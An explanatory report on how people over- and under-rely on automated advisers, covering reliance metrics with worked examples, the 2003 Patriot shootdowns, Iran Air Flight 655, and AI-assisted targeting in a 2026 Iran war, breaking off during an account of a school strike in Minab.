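# How people over-rely and under-rely on AI advisers in defence, driving and medicine

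## Trust, reliance and how to tell whether reliance is right

An AI adviser is a system that recommends, warns, classifies or steers while a person remains responsible for the outcome. Air-defence crews, drivers and doctors all use such systems, which are usually right but sometimes wrong. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, or failing to check it when a check is worthwhile. Standard examples are the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which US air-defence crews fired on friendly aircraft that their system had classified as missiles, and crashes in which drivers had stopped watching the road while Tesla's Autopilot steered. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the system when it is right, as radiologists have done when they passed over cancers that software had correctly marked on mammograms.

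The terms for these errors predate modern AI and come from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as lapses in monitoring or as biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, often caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people working with it. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may originate in a designer's or manager's decision.

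Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that trust is central to why people rely too much or too little on automation. In their example of over-reliance, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe under-reliance in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

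### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is whether they then follow the system's output. Drawing on social psychology, Lee and See describe how beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite case of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

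A questionnaire about trust or reliance is a poor substitute for a record of what people did. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers about relying on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 recent works and found that higher trust and better decisions did not always go together. In one set of loan decisions, conversational explanations raised people's trust but made over-reliance worse. In a medical imaging task, AI support made people's decisions more accurate while their trust stayed level.

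Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. They use "resolution" for how finely trust varies as capability varies. Someone whose trust is correct on average but identical for every case has good calibration and poor resolution, and will follow the system when it is wrong about as readily as when it is right. Reliance calibration, the behavioural counterpart, is how well a person's reliance tracks when the system is right and when it is wrong.

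### Bias, complacency and aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has seldom failed. The terms overlap because someone who has stopped monitoring may miss the same problems the system misses, and may also act on advice that a quick look at the raw data would have shown to be wrong.

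Researchers disagree about why people do this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, which makes it less a flaw of character than the word suggests. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that many errors that seem to come from complacency may instead come from the ordinary ways people decide under uncertainty, which vary with the details of the case, the operator's skill and the computer's design. Employers who accept that account will look at how and when the computer presents its output instead of blaming slackness and telling operators to pay attention.

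The best-known term for under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a system's advice in favour of human judgment despite evidence that the system is better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm err. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 papers that measured reliance through behaviour and mentions other causes of under-reliance, including people's confidence that they can decide without advice. It also finds an imbalance in the research, with 13 of the papers reporting a measure of over-reliance and only eight reporting a measure of under-reliance.

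### The four cells

To score reliance, a researcher needs to know the person's judgment before seeing the advice, the advice itself, and the person's final decision. On a yes-or-no question, the person's first judgment and the AI's advice can each be right or wrong, which makes four cells. If a person alone is right in 80% of cases, the AI is right in 90%, and their errors are independent, 1,000 cases fill the cells as follows:

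| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first judgment right | 720 | 80 |
| Person's first judgment wrong | 180 | 20 |

When the person's first judgment and the AI's advice are both right or both wrong, the advice only confirms what the person already thought. Reliance shows only in the 260 disagreements, and Schemmer and colleagues based two measures on them. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first judgments that the person corrects after right advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first judgments that the person keeps despite wrong advice.

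Suppose the person switches to the AI's answer in 70% of the 180 cases where only the AI is right, and in 40% of the 80 where only the person is. The switches correct 126 wrong judgments and spoil 32 right ones, leaving 48 of the 80 intact. Relative AI reliance is 70%, relative self-reliance is 60%, and the final score is 720 + 126 + 48 = 894. That is 94 better than the person working alone, but slightly worse than the AI working alone (900) and far below the 980 that perfect reliance would bring. Even perfect reliance would miss the last 20 cases, because neither the person nor the AI has the right answer.

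To beat the AI, a person must correct more of its errors than they introduce by rejecting its correct advice. Here the person corrects 48 errors but introduces 54. If they still kept 60% of their right judgments when the AI was wrong, they would have to accept more than 73% of its correct advice to beat it. A more accurate AI is harder to improve on because it leaves fewer errors to correct.

The two measures need to be read together. A person who never switches scores 0% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance, and a person who always switches gets the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier, on cases chosen so that the advice was right half the time. Participants who saw only the advice corrected 29.6% of their wrong first judgments and kept 71.9% of their right ones.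 They therefore switched about equally often whether the advice was right (29.6%) or wrong (28.1%). They were reluctant to change their minds and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

A second group also saw highlights on the words that had swayed the classifier. They switched in 38.9% of the cases where the advice would have corrected them and in 30.6% of those where it misled them, so the highlights may have helped them somewhat to tell good advice from bad. The evidence is weak, because the rise in corrections only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05) and final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups (56.3% against 53.9%). A newer experiment, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), gives less reason to think explanations help. Adding them raised the overall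 score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a reliable difference. Explanations also had much the same effect on how closely people followed the advice whether it was right or wrong.

### Why a wrong outcome does not prove bad reliance

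Both measures grade reliance by the outcome of each case. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this is the wrong standard. They imagine two loan applications with identical details, on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome would make following the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. Or suppose a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and has advice from a system that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the advice is sensible, even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the AI would be expected to do better than the person, and inappropriate otherwise.

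Suppose that in the 1,000 cases a person has no way to notice the AI's errors. The AI then has a 69% chance (180 in 260) of being right in any disagreement, so the best policy is to follow it every time. A person who does this scores 900 but gives up a right answer for a wrong one in 80 cases, and grading by outcome would count each of those as over-reliance. The person who scored 894 had only 32 such cases, so this count makes the worse decision-maker look more careful.

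Whether reliance is right can depend on information about the case at hand. Fok and Weld mention photographers who normally leave the exposure to the camera but override it in snow, where they know it tends to err. Likewise, someone who knows that a system almost never raises a false positive can accept its positive findings and scrutinise the negative ones. An investigator with a single bad outcome therefore has to ask what the person could have known in the time available, and how the system had performed in similar cases. This is hard to judge from accident reports, because inquiries follow the times when relying on the system ended badly, not the many times when the same habit ended well. The strategy standard also has a weakness, because it requires an estimate of how well the person and the AI could each have been expected to do, and that estimate depends on what information they are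 assumed to have had.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a calculation. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and compares this with the level of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. It divides the person's loss in performance into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

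In the example, the person sides with the AI in 158 of the 260 disagreements, or 61%. Someone with perfect insight would do so in 180, or 69%. The person therefore under-relies overall, even while accepting 32 pieces of wrong advice. Had the person sided with the AI equally often but picked the cases perfectly, the score would have been 958. Reliance loss is 22 cases (980 less 958) and discrimination loss is 64 (958 less 894). About three quarters of the total loss comes from choosing the wrong cases, and advice to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not reduce that part.

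Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they re-analysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations brought no improvement because people over-relied on the AI. The re-analysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions.

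### When to act on a warning

Counting right and wrong answers treats all errors alike. With warnings this will not do, since a needless reaction and a missed danger rarely cost the same. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given the warning and whatever else the person knows. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, that is, of acting when there is no danger, and *M* the cost of a miss, that is, of failing to act when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and ignoring the warning has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is the cheaper course when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

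$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}.$$

If a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, a person should act when the danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, they should act when the probability of danger is above 5%.

For a person who knows only that the alarm has sounded, *p* is the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that this value is often low, even for very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds, because dangerous conditions are rare. For example, if 100 cases in 100,000 are dangerous, a detector that catches 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm in only 1% of safe cases will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 9%.

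Whether to act on such an alarm depends on how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, the person should respond every time, even though ten out of eleven alarms will be false. If it is only four times as harmful, the person should respond only when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds 20%, so ignoring this alarm is correct unless other evidence supports it. A record of ignored warnings or needless reactions therefore does not by itself show that someone relies on the alarm too little or too much.

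Getty and colleagues noted that operators often answer low-value warnings slowly or not at all. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Raja Parasuraman, Peter Hancock and a co-author pointed out that because collisions are rare, only a small proportion of alarms in cars will signal a real one, and that drivers dislike false warnings. Parasuraman and Riley laid much of the blame on designers who balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the danger is.

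People learn the opposite habit when the same detector is silent. Of the 98,902 cases in which the imaginary alarm stays quiet, 98,901 are safe. A person who stops looking whenever no alarm sounds will miss only the one unsafe case, which is an omission error.

### What a missing first judgment hides

Many studies record only the advice and the final decision. They count a right final answer as appropriate reliance, a wrong one after wrong advice as over-reliance, and a wrong one after right advice as under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis call this scoring the traditional view and find it in ten of the 22 papers they reviewed. Ten papers use the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a scheme from Federico Cabitza and colleagues for judging whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm.

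Traditional scoring cannot distinguish heavy reliance from none because it leaves out the person's judgment before seeing the advice. For the person who scored 894, the final answer after right advice is right in 846 of 900 cases, or 94%, which suggests excellent use of the system. But the person was already right in 720 of those cases, and took the advice in 70% of the 180 cases where it could help. After wrong advice, the final answer is wrong in 52 of 100 cases, which suggests that the AI misleads the person half the time, but in 20 of those 52 the person was wrong to begin with. Somebody who never looked at the advice could get the same totals if they happened to be weak on the same cases as the AI. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether an AI talked a competent person into an error or the person would have made the error anyway.

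In 20 of the 22 papers, people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. This procedure can alter the behaviour under study. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal than those who saw its prediction immediately, but they were, if anything, slightly worse at telling which of its predictions to accept.

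Setting aside the cases of agreement also discards useful information. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players recorded a guess, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then chose a final answer. Teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AIs had it at first, a gain that the two measures do not count. Agreement could also do harm, as the rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI backed a team's wrong guess.

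Those players knew their task well, which is unusual in this literature. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. The two-step procedure is also hard to use with a missile battery or in a moving car, where the system's output arrives with the evidence or before it and nobody records a first opinion. Accident inquiries and usage logs can show what people did with the advice they had, but seldom what they would have done without it.

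## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose radar tracks flying objects and whose software classifies them. Two soldiers in a truck-mounted cabin watch the results on their screens. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out threats and an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion, the batteries' task was to intercept ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

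John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where air traffic is dense and often hard to identify, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles left Patriot crews too little time for manual control.

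### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the descent fitted the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no answer and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, gives the time from classification to impact as three minutes.

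The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, to reflect what Iraq was known to have.

Several safeguards that might have caught the mistake were not working. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. A reply on Mode 4, the encrypted channel, would have prevented the misclassification. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry listed this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure in the Tornado would have disabled Mode 1 too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio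 and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

The crew's only remaining check was to wait, and the inquiry judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, with little time spent on recognising false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

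### The F/A-18

After a Patriot missile shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but a launcher would not fire until someone returned it to ready. This was meant to give people time to recheck the target.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, reports that an E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking both jets as friendly. Patriot was tracking them as unknown aircraft and did not match its tracks to the E-3's. It then displayed a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, which made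 this in effect an order to fire. Seconds later the system launched, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

The crew could have checked the track. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a Dallas television journalist who had been embedded with the battalion, describes a console tab that would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The crew launched the missiles before anyone had looked at it. CNA likewise says that the operator did not examine the track data before giving the order and had not been following the information that identified the jets as friendly.

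The crew's display looked convincing. It gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position, and indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile. Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre grew more confident as they saw one another's reports, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). But these reports were not independent. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create the track of a missile that did not exist. A second battery could therefore agree because of the same fault.

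The accounts conflict on what the system got wrong. CNA and Central Command say it mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says the track came entirely from interference, and that the interceptor found no missile where it had been sent and locked on to the F/A-18 with its own seeker. The dispute may never be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

The battalion had been seeing false missiles since before the invasion. Riggs was in its operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report later said that a battery in Jordan had seen the same problem before the war, and that sharing its experience could have minimised the problem elsewhere.

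Riggs's unnamed sources say that a battery about 100 miles further south, using the same equipment, also saw an F/A-18 appear as a missile on its screen. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire while they examined the flight data. The sources also say that the next day the battery that had killed White saw 15 missiles at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire but did not, because its officers no longer trusted the system. If these accounts are right, that crew went from over-reliance to general distrust within a day. None of the 15 missiles was real, but if one had been, holding fire could have been as deadly as the earlier mistake.

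### Why the crews trusted the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and described three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links between Patriot, early-warning aircraft and Navy ships were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

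Hawley puts more of the blame on the Army as an institution. He writes that success made the Army complacent after 1991, and that it gave its crews less training and experience. Training consisted largely of what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills", and a crew that completed them counted as ready. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules on human control.

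The job was also hard. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for rare events, and Hawley doubts that any amount of training would make them reliable supervisors of a system like Patriot.

Explanations written after an accident often make it look more predictable than it was. This is less of a concern with Hawley's explanation, because he set out the dangers of automated air defence in an unpublished paper in 1992. He says a senior technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. But he also says his field is good at predicting what kinds of error people will make and poor at predicting when or how often.

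### What a missile alarm was worth

In 30 days of war, the Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged. Suppose that Patriot flagged all nine missiles and also wrongly flagged one sortie in 1,000. That makes 41 false alarms against nine true ones, so only 18% of alarms would be true (their positive predictive value). The board did not publish the real rate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

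| Assumed share of sorties wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Firing is right if a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% | 4.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% | 46 |

The last column applies the earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms. In 1991, a Scud that Patriot had failed to intercept killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. If a miss kills 28 people and a false alarm kills two, as with the Tornado, the rule weights a miss 14 times as heavily as a false alarm. A crew with no way to check should then fire if an alarm has an 18% chance of being real, but not if it has a 2% chance. Riggs refers to hundreds of false missile tracks, which would put the true chance somewhere between these two figures.

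The case for firing at the Tornado was weaker than this, because the alarm was for an anti-radiation missile. In Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a Central Command spokeswoman said Iraq had fired two types of ballistic missile, some rockets and one cruise missile. If that list is complete, every anti-radiation alarm in the war was false. The crew could not have known this, with a minute to decide and a symbol on the screen heading for them. The people who set the software's criteria were better placed to judge because they had time to consider what weapons Iraq had.

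For the F/A-18, the more important question is whether the crew should have checked before firing. If checking an object's speed exposed nine in ten false tracks and never cast doubt on a real missile, the 41 false alarms would fall to about four, and 69% of the remaining alarms would be true. A check that takes seconds is worth making even when firing without one would be defensible. By this standard, the battalion over-relied on the system by not looking at the data, even if firing was a reasonable bet.

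Patriot units fired at 11 supposed threats, nine of which were real. If there were indeed hundreds of false tracks, people and procedures must have kept the units from firing on nearly all of them. Hawley's description of unquestioning trust fits the crews' training better than it fits everything they did.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The US Navy had made a similar mistake on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had taken it for an F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and can direct missiles against them. According to the official inquiry, Aegis's altitude data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner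 appeared on radar.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the Flight 655 shootdown as the opposite of the Patriot cases, with the crew biased against the automation. They write that Aegis identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft and that the crew seemed not to register this. That would be under-reliance if the crew had understood the system's information and disregarded it. There are at least three explanations of the error, and only one comes close to saying that they did.

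The Navy and Congress favoured "scenario fulfilment" as the explanation, in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reinterpret evidence to fit it. The crew had reason to expect an attack because they were already in a fight, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. If this explanation is right, they discounted correct information, probably without knowing it. Later studies cited by Ding dispute this explanation and blame too much information on awkward displays.

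Alternatively, someone may have read the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but had no indicator of how fast it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, told Ding that he had argued for such an indicator until he was screaming at his boss.

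The last explanation is that Aegis, which labelled aircraft with numbers, may have automatically changed the airliner's number and given the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received an accurate report of the Navy plane's descent instead of data on the airliner. In that case their mistake was to rely on the labels, and trusting Aegis more would have made no difference.

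The evidence does not settle whether the crew rejected the system's advice or the data were misread or mislabelled, but the second explanation is at least as well supported. The Vincennes shootdown is therefore a poor example of under-reliance. It shows that a system can hold the right information without its users receiving it, and a clearer display would have done more to fix that than training people to trust the system.

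### The Army's way and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare how the Army uses Patriot and the Navy uses Aegis because the two systems can do much the same things. Both can identify aircraft, rank threats and fire without human input, and both also let people do the identifying. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy gave several sailors the job of identifying each contact, even when Aegis could do it alone, and its training stressed their personal responsibility.

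But doubts about equipment did not always make the Navy more cautious about firing. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised having aircraft check the contact visually. If time was short and no correct reply came, though, the crew had to assume the contact was hostile. A Patriot crew drew the same conclusion in 2003 when the Tornado did not reply.

On 22 December 2024 another Navy cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. Both crew members ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people on the ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over, did not know that the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and missed several signs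 that the aircraft was friendly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the data link that shared aircraft positions had also been dropping out. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reports.

Faulty IFF and weak links to other units also contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Involving more people in identification does not help much if they all lack the same information. A handful of accidents cannot show which service's approach is safer, because nobody has published how many contacts each service identified correctly.

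### Did the fault lie in how the systems were built?

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks most explanations of the two accidents start too late. He traces both to how the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, officials fix the requirements first, contractors build to them, and operators try the system only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the Aegis requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. The Navy's report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

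The argument is strongest where people knew about a flaw and did not fix it. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operator training. Hawley, who otherwise stresses training, also says the Army evaluated Patriot too late to rethink its design.

Ding is less convincing when he argues that even experienced crews could not have reduced the risk much because they had too little time and information. The battery further south had the same software and held its fire, and White's battery held its fire the next day. Ding also concedes that the false tracks were hard to foresee during development, but the experience in Jordan suggests that the Army could have warned its crews once the tracks appeared, without changing any software.

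Ding's choice of cases also weakens his argument. Three are accidents with systems built the old way. The fourth is a success: the flight-planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which developers had built with constant feedback from users. Scheduling flights differs too much from identifying missiles for the comparison to isolate the effect of the development method. The evidence supports Ding's claim that early design decisions made these errors more likely, but it does not show that those decisions mattered more than training or communications.

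### What has changed since

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded first by barring crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the danger of the restriction never became apparent. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

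The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better IFF and better links between units. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch and now accepts that the system can be wrong. Trainees practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. According to Ding, the military also updated the software and displays. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations made after the loss of the Tornado. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry had also recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

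Hawley considered the changes incomplete. Training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job. In tests of new Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when crews met unscripted situations they had not trained for.

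## AI-assisted targeting and intelligence in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, acknowledged using AI tools to manage the data. A Patriot crew has about a minute to judge an object already in the air. In the Iran war, AI advised people earlier, as they drew up target lists and wrote intelligence reports. Errors at that stage can go unnoticed for years, but people also have more time to find them.

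### What the Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system gathers satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

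Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target, and a person can confirm or reject the label. Once the user picks a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, based on limits such as time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly described Maven matching units to targets in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A person still approves the strike, but Watson (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that by then algorithms have increasingly determined which information people see and which targets come first.

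Language models were added later. Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, lets analysts question the data in plain language, and such models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Accounts of what Claude did in Iran differ. The Wall Street Journal reported that CENTCOM used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure matches the number of targets hit that day, but Claude is unlikely to have originated all of them, since CENTCOM already had a target list compiled over decades. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role,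 in which Claude scanned and summarised documents.

The gain in speed is better documented. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models increased speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CENTCOM's commander called the Iran campaign nearly double the scale of the Iraq war's opening assault, so the larger benefit may have been needing fewer staff.

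Targeting can become faster without leaving less time for analysis. Drew Cukor, a founder of Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On that split, a target that took 100 minutes under the old system needed three minutes of analysis. Working ten times faster would leave ten minutes, which is still enough for those three. But if the fivefold gain multiplies the tenfold one, the whole job has to fit into two minutes, and the analysis must be cut. Cukor's percentages are only a rough impression, but CSIS's assurance that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour may hold only up to a certain speed.

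A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could spend longer than that on each target because they could work in parallel and planners had chosen many fixed sites long before the war.

Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited in Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS reports large improvements since then. The 2024 figures also measure how well Maven recognises things in images, whereas the worst known targeting error of the war began with an entry in a database.

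### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

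Most of what is known about the cause of the school strike comes from unnamed officials. In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised the investigation for a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration.

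The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Walls and separate entrances had apparently cut it off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American databases continued to list the site as military.

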